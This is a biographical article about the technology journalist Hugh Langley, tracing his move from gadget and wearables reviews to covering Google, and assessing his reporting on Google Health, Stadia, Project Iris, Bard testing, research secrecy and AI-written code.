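# Hugh Langley: Technology Journalist Covering Google at Business Insider

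## From gadget reviews to the Google beat

Hugh Langley is a technology journalist who covers Google and its parent company, Alphabet, for the business news site Business Insider. He came to that job from consumer gadget sites, where he spent several years writing about smartwatches, fitness trackers and virtual-reality headsets. Most of the public information about his career comes from short biographies and article lists on the sites he has written for. The biographies give his jobs and subjects but almost no dates, so the products he covered are often the best guide to when he worked at each site.

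### Film, music and TechRadar

Langley started out freelancing about music and film while he was studying. *Hugh Langley*, his author biography on Wareable, a site he later joined, describes his subjects as "bad indie bands and slightly better movies". He has written for the film magazines Total Film and Little White Lies, as well as for T3, Wired and the newspaper China Daily.

He moved into technology journalism at the start of the wearables boom, when companies were trying to sell computers for the wrist, face and ears. Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a tiny display above one eye, was widely discussed. The Oculus Rift, the headset that revived interest in virtual reality, was still raising money on Kickstarter. That campaign ran in August 2012, so he probably started in 2012 or soon after.

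He then spent about three years writing news, features and reviews for TechRadar, a consumer technology site. *Hugh Langley*, his TechRadar biography, lists him as the site's former news editor and mentions that he once accidentally linked its homepage to a rival publication. It also lists many other outlets, including The Telegraph, IGN, Gizmodo and TrustedReviews. It counts the Australian, Indian and Singaporean editions of Business Insider separately, which probably means that they reprinted his stories, not that he held three more jobs.

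### Wareable and The Ambient

He went from TechRadar to Wareable, a site about wearable technology. Paul Lamkin and James Stables launched it in 2014, according to Wareable's *Paul Lamkin*. Langley was working there by December 2016, when the fitness-tracker company Fitbit bought the smartwatch maker Pebble. He covered the purchase as business news and also wrote a piece warning Pebble owners that the deal was not good news for them.

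A month later he was at CES, the consumer electronics show held every January in Las Vegas. Wareable's list of his headlines from that week includes stories about a smart umbrella that warns its owner of storms and smartglasses that Vuzix, a veteran of that business, was making for work and play. He also wrote about why the chief executive of Withings, a maker of health gadgets, thought 10,000 steps a day was not enough.

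Much of Langley's coverage that week was about virtual reality. One recurring problem was positional tracking, which follows the wearer's movements through a room so that the picture moves to match. Early headsets did this with sensors around the room, a cable to a powerful computer, or both. Langley tried a wireless headset from the Chinese company Pico. He also tested a system from a start-up called Eonite that put the tracking into the headset itself ("inside-out" tracking) by doing squats in a stranger's living room while wearing it. And he wrote about HTC's decision to build an ecosystem around its Vive headset before making a second version.

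Langley repeatedly wrote about Google in this work, but as one hardware company among many. Around spring 2017 he wrote about Google's direction after Glass in augmented reality, which lays digital images over the wearer's view of the real world. He returned to the subject at Business Insider with Project Iris, a later Google effort. In another Wareable piece he covered Google's reported plans for headsets beyond the Daydream View, its cheap holder that turned a phone into a virtual-reality display. When Google updated the Daydream View in autumn 2017, Langley remarked that readers could easily have missed it among the new smart speakers.

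His other main subject was health. In early 2018 Langley wrote about the accuracy of heart-rate sensors and rumours that Apple and others were working on ways to track blood sugar without breaking the skin. He also reported Fitbit's purchase of Twine Health, a service for people with chronic conditions. A few months later he covered the theft of data from about 150 million accounts on the diet app MyFitnessPal, and returned to Siren, a start-up developing socks to detect foot problems in people with diabetes.

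For much of this work, Langley tested devices on himself. To compare sleep trackers, he once went to bed with two strapped to each arm. Readers who doubt a test like that can buy the same gadgets and repeat it. But such tests are little help in finding out what a company is planning, or whether a product will still exist in a year.

Langley became an editor, but the date is known only roughly. Around the turn of 2018 he was still referring to "our Editor Mike", so somebody else then had the title at Wareable. *Hugh Langley*, an undated contributor's note at the BBC's Science Focus magazine, describes him as editor at both Wareable and The Ambient, a sister site about smart homes. The Ambient launched in January 2018, so the note must refer to that year or later.

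### The Bragi sale

In early April 2019, Wareable reported that Bragi, a Munich company that made wireless earbuds, had sold its product business. Langley had been following Bragi for at least two years. His pieces from CES 2017 include "How Bragi blew my mind at CES with a helicopter and a hairdresser", about a demonstration of 3D audio, and a few months later he wrote about hearing its chief executive, Nikolaj Hviid, talk about humans in terms of resolution. The outlets that picked up the 2019 story credited Wareable without naming a reporter, so it can't be attributed to Langley, but the reporting resembles that in the Google stories he later wrote.

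Bragi had raised $3.3 million on Kickstarter in 2014 for the Dash, according to *Bragi Sells Dash to Continue Focus on Software* (2019), an article on the voice-technology site Voicebot. The Dash was a "hearable", a wireless earbud with a small computer inside that stored music and tracked exercise on land and in water. A second version, the Dash Pro, added live translation. Hviid now told Wareable that Bragi would make no more consumer hardware and would earn its money by licensing its patents and its AI, a machine-learning platform called NanoAI that was designed to run entirely on small devices. As an example, he described a power drill that uses vibration to identify what it is drilling through and can alert the user to the material ahead.

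Bragi's chief executive told Wareable about the sale on the record but, according to the Apple news site 9to5Mac, would describe the purchaser only as a "third-party buyer". Wareable had also noticed that Bragi's online store ran out of stock in January and was never restocked, which anyone could have checked online. Its most interesting claim, that both Fitbit and Google had held talks with Bragi about an acquisition, was the hardest to check because it came from anonymous sources. AppleInsider, summarising the same report, described these as "early talks" and noted that both companies declined to comment.

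Bragi soon confirmed the sale to TechCrunch, another technology site, and said it took place in March, as Engadget's *Bragi sells off its in-ear headphone business as it focuses on software* (2019) reported on 1 April. The confirmation did not support the claim about Fitbit and Google, which still depended on anonymous sources. Even proof of talks would not have shown that either company was the buyer.

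Hviid and Wareable also disagreed about what the sale meant. Hviid presented it as the end of a planned change, saying in his statement that Bragi had "completed its transformation" into a licensing company. His 2018 comment to The Verge that 70 percent of Bragi's development work was on AI and software gives this some support. Wareable was harsher, writing in an unsigned follow-up, *Bragi's wearable exit proves just how hard it is to make a true hearable*, that Bragi had "admitted defeat". The site recalled meetings in March 2018 at which the company was already promoting NanoAI but also promising better sound and a walkie-talkie feature for the Dash. Wareable's *April 2019 Archive* (2019) lists the follow-up under 2 April.

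Outside commentators tended to agree with Wareable. Engadget judged that competition from Apple, Samsung and the established headphone brands had pushed Bragi out of hardware. David Kemp, a hearing-industry manager who wrote for Voicebot, thought Bragi had arrived too early, with earbuds that paired unreliably, and that Apple's simpler AirPods had then solved the problem. Wareable's account and Hviid's are not really incompatible. Bragi did have a software plan before the sale, but a year earlier it was telling reporters that the earbuds had a future too. A newsroom with only Hviid's statement would have missed that, but Wareable could compare the statement with its older conversations.

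### Covering one company

Langley seems to have still been at Wareable when the Bragi story ran, and he was writing about Google for Business Insider by summer 2020, which would put the move within a period of about fifteen months. He could have moved earlier, because the last Wareable articles under his name that can be dated with confidence are from spring 2018. Undated biographies on Wareable and TechRadar both give his title at Business Insider as "correspondent", and TechRadar's adds that he covers Google and Alphabet.

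Google created Alphabet in 2015 as a holding company and became its largest subsidiary. Google kept search, advertising, YouTube, the Android phone system and most of the other products people associate with it. Businesses further from that core, such as the health company Verily and the self-driving car company Waymo, became separate companies under Alphabet. Sundar Pichai has been chief executive of both Google and Alphabet since December 2019, so a reporter can hardly cover one without the other. Google's announcement in November 2019 that it would buy Fitbit also brought Langley's old subject closer to his new one.

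A reporter on a company beat covers a single business continuously. The reporter reads its financial results and court filings, attends its product launches, and tracks who has been promoted and who has left. On the Google beat, AI has taken up a growing share of this work. Over months and years, the reporter also gets to know people who work at the company. A gadget writer at a trade show mostly meets executives and publicists with something to sell, whereas an engineer whose project has just lost its funding usually calls only a reporter whose name he or she already knows.

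Leaked memos come from such contacts. An employee passes a reporter an internal document, such as an executive's email to staff, slides for an all-hands meeting or a reorganisation plan. The reporter then has to establish that it is real, usually by finding a second person who received it or by asking the company. The reporter also asks the company for comment before publication, and the story quotes or summarises the document along with any response. A genuine memo is strong evidence of what managers told their staff on a given day, but much weaker evidence of what will happen next, since managers change their minds and also write memos to reassure people or hurry them along.

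When there is no document, the reporter depends on people. The reporter ordinarily knows who an unnamed source is and how they got the information, but agrees not to publish their name. Employees ask for this because they have usually signed confidentiality agreements and could lose their jobs. The reporter tries to find others who know the same thing independently, and describes the sources as precisely as is safe, often with a stock phrase such as "people familiar with the matter". Readers get information that no company would volunteer, but they have to trust the reporter's judgement of sources they can't identify. Even an honest source may have seen only part of a project, and a less honest one may want to damage a rival team.

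A company's response helps readers when it confirms or denies a claim, because they can hold the company to that statement later. But large companies very often decline to comment, as Fitbit and Google did over Bragi, and they may do so whether or not the talks took place.

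## Google's health, gaming and glasses projects

### Google Health

One of Langley's first traceable stories for Business Insider, written with his colleague Blake Dodge in August 2020, profiled the people who ran Google's health business. When Google broke up the division a year later, Langley and Dodge obtained the internal memo.

Google had formed Google Health in 2018 to bring its medical projects together. The company hired David Feinberg, then head of Geisinger Health, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, to run it. The division absorbed the health team of DeepMind, Alphabet's AI research company, and developed Care Studio, a tool that helps doctors search patients' records.

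In June 2021, Business Insider reported that Google was moving more than 130 of Google Health's roughly 700 employees to other teams, including Search and Fitbit. Feinberg said the change would make the division faster and more effective, according to the trade news site Healthcare Dive.

On 19 August 2021, Cerner, which sells electronic health-record systems, announced that Feinberg would be its next chief executive. The same day Jeff Dean, Feinberg's boss and the head of Google's research division, wrote to employees that Google Health would no longer function as a single organisation. Business Insider, then called Insider, published the story the next day. Many sites that repeated it credited only the publication, but Fierce Healthcare's *Google says health projects will continue even as it unwinds dedicated health* names Langley and Dodge as the reporters. *Google Health is dead. (But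 this isn't the end of 'Google health.')* (2021), a briefing from the healthcare research firm Advisory Board, also cites the story as "Langley/Dodge".

Dean's memo assigned each team a new boss. Karen DeSalvo, the chief medical officer, whose team dealt with clinical and regulatory questions, would report to Kent Walker, the chief legal officer. The clinicians working on the records tool would report directly to Dean. The health AI group, whose work included medical imaging, would report to Yossi Matias, the vice president of search and AI. Google also split up a central business development team. Former employees had told Business Insider that this team looked for ways to make money from health. Fierce Healthcare put the number of people affected at 570, which is 700 minus those transferred in June.

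Other sites garbled a few details in retelling the story. Lovett's *Google dismantles health division in strategy overhaul* placed the clinicians and DeSalvo under the chief legal officer, while Fierce Healthcare, Healthcare Dive and others said the clinicians would report to Dean. Healthcare Dive also called DeSalvo Google's chief marketing officer, presumably because someone expanded "CMO" incorrectly.

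Google confirmed the memo, according to Advisory Board, and a spokesperson said there would be no layoffs. The company's statement described health as "a growing, company-wide effort" and promised that the Google Health name would survive. DeSalvo wrote on Twitter that weekend that moving teams closer to Google's core areas would be "good for execution". On the Monday, Dean tweeted that Google's health work had broadened across Search, Cloud, YouTube and Fitbit, so the company was moving "some" teams closer to those products and continuing to nurture earlier-stage research. *Google Health is being dismantled, but Big Tech’s quixotic health ambitions persist* (Mukherjee, 2021), written for Fortune, quoted his tweet. The tweet was consistent with the memo but gave little indication that the division was gone.

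Analysts disagreed about whether this amounted to a failure. Jeff Becker, a healthcare analyst at the research firm CB Insights, told Fierce Healthcare that Google had never resolved its "fractured healthcare strategy". Google had hired Feinberg to supply a single strategy, and Becker saw the June transfers as an early sign that it was giving up on that. Even so, he thought it might be more practical to leave health products to the businesses that knew them. Jordan Angers, an analyst at Advisory Board, was more positive. She argued that the division's products had different users and little in common, so managers could now spend their time improving each one instead of trying to make them fit together.

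Google seems to have carried out the plan in the memo while keeping one senior person in charge of all its health work. In mid-September Business Insider published a list of 20 people leading that work. *Google switches health gears*, a summary of the list in Becker's Hospital Review, does not name who wrote it. It reports that DeSalvo came first, as chief health officer overseeing Google's healthcare efforts worldwide, and that the list also included Garth Graham, who ran health partnerships at YouTube. So Langley and Dodge were right that the unified division had ended, though Google's health work continued, as the company had said.

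### Verily

The 2021 memo did not affect Verily because it was a separate company under Alphabet. In December 2024, Langley and Dodge wrote about Verily's future in "Verily's plan for 2025: Raise money, pivot to AI, and break up with Google".

The break-up was already well advanced. In February 2025, Verily's chief executive, Gillett (2025), wrote in *Verily in '25 and beyond* that in December the company had finished separating its computer infrastructure from Google's. That October, Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, testified in a federal trial over Google's advertising technology that Verily had spent two and a half years moving off Google's systems. Her testimony independently supports Gillett's account and, because she gave it under oath, is better evidence than a press statement. Bloomberg's *Alphabet Plans Sale, Spinoff of Verily Unit, Executive Says*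 (2025) reported that the purpose of the move was to let Alphabet sell Verily or spin it off.

Verily also pivoted to AI. Its many earlier projects included eye scans to predict heart disease and a centre for treating opioid addiction. In 2025 it closed its medical device division, which Engadget's *Alphabet no longer has a controlling stake in its life sciences business* described as a possible sign of the shift towards AI. Its main products now include a platform that organises medical records, genetic data and readings from wearables for AI systems to analyse, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

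Verily did raise money, though slightly later than Langley and Dodge's headline implied. It announced a $300 million funding round in March 2026, and the new investment reduced Alphabet to a minority shareholder.

### Stadia

Stadia was Google's attempt to let people play video games without a console. Games ran on machines in Google's data centres, which sent video to the player's screen and received the player's button presses. Google launched the service in November 2019 and set up studios to make games for it. It closed the studios in February 2021, saying it would concentrate on publishing other developers' games and look for ways to bring the technology to partners.

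A year later, on 4 February 2022, Langley (2022) reported in *Inside Google's Plan to Salvage Its Stadia Gaming Service* that Google had largely replaced the first of those aims with the second. It was mostly pursuing white-label deals, in which one company supplies a product and another offers it under its own name, and was pitching the technology as "Google Stream". Google had "deprioritized" the consumer service, in the wording quoted by VGC's *Google is reportedly quietly 'deprioritizing' and rebranding Stadia*, and was less interested in paying for blockbuster games.

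Langley named Peloton and the game companies Capcom and Bungie as partners, but the deals were at different stages, and at least some were too tentative for that word. Peloton had talked to Google about using its technology to run games on Peloton bikes, and in 2021 Peloton announced the first game, Lanebreak, and ran a closed demonstration. Capcom wanted to let people try new games on its website. Bungie, the studio behind Destiny, was considering its own streaming platform, which would run on Google's technology. Android Central's *Google reportedly in talks with Peloton, Bungie, and more over Stadia tech* noted that Langley's sources did not know whether Sony's agreement to buy Bungie would end those talks. Game Informer's *Google Stadia Has Reportedly Been Deprioritized, Might Become ‘Google Stream’* (2022) also described Google's dealings with Peloton and Bungie as conversations.

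Langley relied on current and former Stadia employees this time, rather than a leaked memo. The most widely repeated figure came from a single source, who estimated that about 20% of the effort still went into the consumer platform. Chrome Unboxed, a site about Google's Chromebook laptops, presented this as how Google itself divided its focus, with 20% for players and up to 80% for Google Stream. The figure was a guess, probably about how colleagues were spending their time.

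Other parts of the story were more certain. AT&T had already used Stadia's technology in October 2021 to let its customers play Batman: Arkham Knight in a web browser. Phil Harrison, the head of Stadia, had moved down a level and now reported to the vice president for subscription services instead of to Rick Osterloh, who ran Google's devices business. Langley wrote that Google might be losing patience because Stadia had aimed for a million monthly users by the end of 2020 and fell about a quarter short. Former employees told him that Stadia also had trouble keeping the users it attracted.

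Google told Business Insider that it was still focused on bringing great games to Stadia in 2022 but, as Chrome Unboxed pointed out, did not deny any of the details in Langley's story. On the day the story appeared, Stadia's Twitter account promised more than 100 new games that year. The promise did not contradict Langley, because a company can add 100 games, especially cheap ones, to a service it is neglecting.

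Within weeks, Google made the white-label business official. In March 2022 it began offering Stadia's technology through its cloud division, calling it Immersive Stream for Games instead of Google Stream. In June Capcom used it for a free browser demo of Resident Evil Village, much as Langley had described. In *The heart of Google's Stadia tech is now being licensed out*, PC Gamer's Stanton advised players not to expect either a sudden shutdown of the consumer service or a great comeback.

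On 29 September 2022 Google announced that it would close Stadia because too few people were using it, and the service went offline on 18 January 2023. Google refunded what customers had spent on games and hardware through its stores. The closure fits Langley's story well, since he had shown clearly that the consumer service was weak. He had not predicted a closure, though, and his sources probably could not have, because Stadia's own staff did not know about the decision until Google announced it.

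The plan to rescue Stadia also failed. 9to5Google found only one public use of Immersive Stream after AT&T's, a Capcom demo. Peloton never appeared as a customer. In March 2023, Google executive Jack Buser said the company had stopped offering the technology to other businesses because it was tied to Stadia. Langley had correctly reported where Google was putting its effort in early 2022, but the most newsworthy deals mostly came to nothing.

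### Project Iris

Langley had written about Google's plans for augmented reality since his time at Wareable. In June 2023 he reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that Google had cancelled Project Iris, an attempt to build and sell its own augmented-reality glasses.

The Verge had first revealed Iris in January 2022, describing an early device that looked like ski goggles and that Google hoped to launch in 2024. Business Insider's sources now said that the goggles were a different project, the beginning of a headset that Google was developing with Samsung, partly out of fear of what Apple was planning. Iris looked much more like ordinary glasses.

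The distinction matters because only Google's partnership with Samsung, announced in February 2023, was going ahead. Anyone who still thought Iris was the goggles could easily have concluded from the June report that Google was giving up on augmented reality altogether.

About 300 people worked on Iris, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reportedly ends ‘Iris’ augmented reality glasses project* (2023). An early version closely resembled Focals, the smart glasses made by North, a Canadian company that Google bought in 2020. Google showed a later version at its developer conference in May 2022 without naming it, as 9to5Google explained in its account of the report. Those glasses displayed a live translation of what another person was saying.

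Business Insider's sources blamed the cancellation on layoffs, reorganisations and the departure of Clay Bavor, who had led Google's work on virtual and augmented reality. They also complained that managers kept changing the strategy. Google would now concentrate on software it could license to other manufacturers, as it had done with Android phones. It was building a version of Android for Samsung's headset and another, "micro XR", for glasses. Engineers were testing micro XR on a prototype known internally as Betty.

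Neither SiliconANGLE nor 9to5Google reported a comment from Google. On 10 July 2023, two weeks after the story, the engineer Mark Lucovsky announced on Twitter that he had left Google, and blamed changes in leadership and "Google's unstable commitment and vision". He had joined in late 2021 to build the operating system for Iris and other devices. Royle (2023), in *Google loses its top engineering exec for augmented reality as he blasts*, connected his complaint with the Iris report. Lucovsky did not mention the cancellation, and he was not a neutral witness, having resigned in frustration. But he had run the software side of the project, and he made the same complaint under his own name as the anonymous employees.

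Google later returned to smart glasses. In December 2024 it announced Android XR, an operating system for headsets and glasses. In May 2025 it demonstrated glasses running the software and named the eyewear brands Warby Parker and Gentle Monster as partners. Samsung's headset, which resembles ski goggles, went on sale that October as the Galaxy XR.

This is close to what Business Insider described in 2023. Google supplied the software and other companies put their names on the hardware, whereas Iris was supposed to be Google's own product. Two Google employees had also said that Iris might one day come back. That caveat was sensible, but it makes the report of the cancellation harder to test, because new Google glasses could count as either a revival of Iris or a new project. The prediction about software was riskier, since it would have been wrong if Google had gone back to building glasses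 alone, but it has held up well.

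## Google's AI race

Until the end of 2022, AI was just one of several subjects Langley covered, along with others such as Google Health and Project Iris. His earliest traceable story about AI was about a dismissal. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google reorganised much of the company to catch up, and AI became Langley's main subject.

### The firing of Margaret Mitchell

In February 2021, Langley reported that Google had fired Margaret Mitchell, a co-lead of its Ethical AI team, which studied the harms AI can cause. The other co-lead, Timnit Gebru, had left two months earlier after an argument over a paper.

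Gebru, Mitchell and several colleagues had written a paper on the risks of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. Google's managers asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She replied with conditions for staying. Google treated her reply as a resignation, while Gebru said the company had fired her. Jeff Dean, the research chief, told staff that the paper ignored too much relevant work.

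Mitchell then searched company correspondence for evidence that Gebru had suffered discrimination and harassment, according to a source cited in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021). Google locked her out of her corporate email in January. On 19 February she wrote on Twitter, "I'm fired." Google told Axios that she had broken its code of conduct and security policies, including by copying confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems.

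Nobody disputed the main fact in Langley's story, which other reporters also had, but there was disagreement about the reason for it. Both explanations could be true, since someone collecting evidence of discrimination might well copy confidential documents, but outsiders could not judge from Google's statement how serious the copying was. On the same day, Google told employees that it had finished investigating Gebru's exit. It did not release those findings either, but it announced that it would tie executives' pay to diversity and inclusion efforts.

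The affair also led Samy Bengio, the manager both women had reported to and considered an ally, to resign in April. Grant, Eidelson and Bass (2021) reported his resignation in *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group*, citing an email to his staff. Google had reorganised the research group in February and put the rest of the ethics team under another executive.

The disputed paper still came out in March 2021, listing Mitchell as an author under the name "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Two years later, when Google was worried about competitors, Langley reported on a much broader change in what its researchers could publish.

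### Testing Bard

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and more than a million people used it within five days. Google, whose search business depends on people asking it questions, declared a "code red" and rushed to release its own chatbot.

Google unveiled Bard on 6 February 2023 with a short demonstration in which the chatbot wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Grant Tremblay, an astrophysicist, pointed out the error the next day. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value on 8 February, according to a timeline by CMSWire, a trade site about digital business. Employees complained on Google's internal meme board that the announcement was "rushed" and "botched".

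A week later, on 15 February, Langley reported that Pichai had asked every employee to spend two to four hours testing Bard. Pichai made the request in a company-wide email, which other outlets saw the same day. CMSWire quoted him inviting staff to "pressure test Bard and make the product better" in an internal "dogfood", the industry's term for a company using its own product before customers do. He wrote that thousands of people inside and outside Google were already checking Bard's answers for quality, safety and "groundedness in real-world information".

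Pichai also tried to calm employees. He called the moment "uncomfortably exciting" and reminded them that some of Google's most successful products had not been first to market. That was true of its search engine, but the point was convenient two weeks after he had promised investors he would pursue AI "boldly" and one week after the share price had fallen.

In his email, Pichai said how much time he wanted from employees but little about what they would do with it. CNBC reported that Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive in charge of search, sent a second email with a page of instructions. Raghavan asked employees to rewrite Bard's bad answers on topics they understood well. According to 9to5Google, he offered a badge for their internal profiles as a reward.

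Employees who did this were producing training material. Chatbot makers usually first train a model on enormous amounts of existing text, from which it learns to predict what comes next. They then give it questions paired with good answers and adjust it so that similar answers become more likely. A question and its rewritten answer can serve as one of those pairs. According to the instructions, Bard "learns best by example". AI companies often pay contractors to write such examples.

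Google wanted Bard's answers to be polite, casual and neutral, according to the rules for rewriting them that Goodwin summarised for people who work on search in *Googlers urged to help improve Bard, its AI chatbot*. Employees were supposed to write in the first person but not describe Bard as a person, suggest that it had emotions or claim that it had human-like experiences. Only months before, Google had fired an engineer who insisted that LaMDA, the language model underneath Bard, was sentient.

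Google told staff to click a thumbs-down on hateful or abusive answers, and on those giving legal, medical or financial advice, rather than rewrite them. The caution is understandable, as most Google employees are not doctors or lawyers. But developers learn from a thumbs-down only that an answer was bad, not how to improve it, so the exercise produced the most detailed corrections on subjects where mistakes were less likely to hurt somebody.

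Together, the two stories also qualify what Pichai said about responsibility. Thousands of employees trying out a chatbot will find many ordinary mistakes, including ones like the telescope error. They are less likely to find problems that appear only when someone deliberately attacks the system or when a person in distress asks it for help. Specialist testers look for those problems. Google may have been testing for them separately, but the emails were about improving the product quickly.

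On 21 March, Google opened a waiting list for Bard to the public in the United States and Britain. In an email to staff that day, Pichai warned that "things will go wrong" (Fortune, 2023) and said about 80,000 of them had tested the chatbot, more than two in five of Alphabet's roughly 190,000 employees. If each had spent the two hours Pichai asked for, the total would have been 160,000 hours, or about 80 years of full-time work. He didn't count their hours, so the real total could be much smaller.

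### Publishing less research

Google had two large AI laboratories, DeepMind in London and the Google Brain team in California. On 20 April 2023 Pichai merged them into Google DeepMind under Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, and Dean became chief scientist. Alba and Love (2023) described the merger as Google's latest attempt to avoid falling behind.

In May, Langley and his colleague Tom Maxwell reported that Google would be more selective about the AI research it published. This was a large change for a company whose researchers had published nearly 500 papers since 2019. "Attention Is All You Need," Google's most famous paper, introduced the transformer in 2017. Almost all large language models use this design, and the T in ChatGPT stands for it.

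The Washington Post gave a more specific account that month. Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*, which reproduces the opening of the Post's story, describes a quarterly meeting of the research division in February 2023. Dean told his staff that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers, and that Google would now share papers only after turning the work into products. Two people with knowledge of the meeting described this to the Post anonymously, and the newspaper interviewed 11 current and former employees for the story.

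Langley and Maxwell's account of Google being more selective suggests that some papers would never appear, whereas under Dean's rule, as the Post described it, a paper could still come out once the product had. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, citing the Post, added that Google had also introduced new ways of evaluating work so that research would reach products faster. A researcher might therefore be kept from publishing a paper because it helped a rival or because nobody had yet found a product for it.

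Dean had a point about OpenAI, which released its first GPT model, a transformer, in 2018, a year after Google's paper. But that paper was already public, so the new policy could protect only later discoveries, and only until competitors made them independently or hired the researchers responsible.

Secrecy about products is normal in business, but it matters more in AI because outsiders depend on papers to check what companies say about their systems. A paper that explains how researchers built and tested a model lets others repeat the experiment and look for errors and weaknesses the researchers missed. Without the paper, outsiders can still test the finished chatbot with questions, but they usually can't tell whether a fault came from the training data, the training method or a filter added afterwards. Under Dean's rule, they would get the paper only after the public had started using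 the product.

By February 2024, Google had shared little about the inner workings of Gemini, its most advanced family of models. One person Semafor quoted that month said the general loss of openness had "put a damper on academic investigations". Meta was the exception, letting others download its Llama models. Anthropic said it published all its safety research, but it withheld findings about how to make models more capable.

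By 2025, people inside Google DeepMind were complaining that evidence of faults in existing systems was being withheld. In 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had argued that giving AI away was a bad idea if it was going to become extremely powerful. His argument supports withholding methods for building stronger systems, but it hardly justifies withholding evidence that an existing system has faults.

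In April 2025, the Financial Times reported the complaints of seven current and former research scientists, who said Google DeepMind had made its vetting tougher and added bureaucracy. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* reproduces part of the report. According to three former researchers, the laboratory was most reluctant to release innovations that competitors could use and papers that made Gemini look bad. It also held some papers back for six months. Both the delays and the selectivity fit the Post's account and Langley and Maxwell's. In The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the chief executive of the start-up Iris.ai objected that the rules would slow progress across the field. The reluctance to publish bad news about Gemini seems the more serious problem for outside scrutiny, because Google's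 own researchers know the model best.

Google was also slow to publish a safety report for one of its new models. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, by many accounts the best model in the world at the time, without one. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, called this "one of the most irresponsible" releases in recent memory and said it broke promises Google had made to the US government. Google had signed voluntary commitments at the White House in 2023 that included publishing such reports. The company called the release experimental and published a short report about three weeks later, when people were already using the model.

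In April 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind was using noncompete agreements to stop some of its British staff from joining rivals for up to a year. The company continued to pay some of them during that time.

Like Google, other AI companies were becoming more secretive. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored leading AI companies on how much they disclose about their models. The average had fallen from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40, though part of the drop may come from the team changing some of the questions and adding companies. Klyman took a job at Google that October, after the team had finalized the scores. Stanford HAI (2025), the university institute that announced the results, also stressed how widely the companies differed.

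By 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic no longer disclosed what software, how much computing power or how much data they used to train their models, according to a Stanford report cited by The Information. Academics need those details to reproduce a result. Governments can also use the amount of computing power to roughly estimate the size of a training effort, even when the company says nothing about what the model can do.

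### AI-written code

In April 2026 Langley reported that AI was generating 75% of the new code at Google, up from 50% the previous autumn. The figure came from Google, which said its engineers reviewed the code. In October 2024 Pichai had put the share at just over 25%.

The number doesn't mean that AI was doing three quarters of the engineers' work, because programmers also decide what to build, investigate faults and check one another's changes. Reviewing AI-written code can also take a long time, particularly if it looks right but contains errors.

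The share also depends on how Google counts. The company has previously calculated such a share by dividing the number of characters programmers accepted from AI suggestions by the total of those characters and the ones they typed themselves. By that method, an engineer who accepts 300 lines and types 100 of similar length has a share of 75%, even if the task needed only 50. Google may count differently now that AI agents write whole changes on their own.

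The increase in AI's share of Google's code from 50% to 75% also does not prove that engineers were writing less. If Google had produced twice as much code in total, its engineers would have written as much as before, because a quarter of the new total equals half of the old one. To measure productivity, Google would have to compare the useful software its engineers finished with the time they spent on it. Pichai gave such an estimate in June 2025, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AI had made Google's engineers about 10% faster. AI was generating roughly 30% of the company's code at the time.

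Langley's story is still good evidence of how quickly Google's engineers were changing the way they worked. It also shows how far AI had spread across his beat. In 2021 he could cover AI at Google through the researchers who studied it, but by 2026 it affected the daily work of nearly every programmer at the company.

### The beat in 2026

Google's position in the race changed quickly. Gemini 3 beat competing models in late 2025, and this time OpenAI declared a code red. Business Insider reported in 2026 that Google's next Gemini models were running late. Fortune (2026) also described missed deadlines in August, along with staff burnout, and judged that Google's models could no longer compete with the best American ones.

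That month Google moved control of its AI work from London to California, where Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge, according to Constantin (2026) in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*. Hassabis stepped back from running the work and became chief scientist. He replaced Dean, who was leaving, according to Montti (2026) in *Google Chief Scientist Who Helped Build Modern Search And AI Steps Away*.

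Constantin noted that people disagreed about why Hassabis had stepped back. One person quoted by Fortune blamed a habit at Google, saying that when something is going badly, "their solution is to just do a huge reorg" and move computing power and priorities elsewhere. Fortune's assessment of the models was soon out of date, because by December Gemini 4 was among the strongest available to the public. A reporter covering Google now has to follow its models as well as the people in charge of them.

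Langley does not appear to have stated a view on the risks of AI. His biographies cover his jobs and interests but don't mention one. His choice of stories doesn't show what he thinks either, because anyone covering Google in these years would have had to write about Mitchell's firing, Bard and the company's AI-written code.
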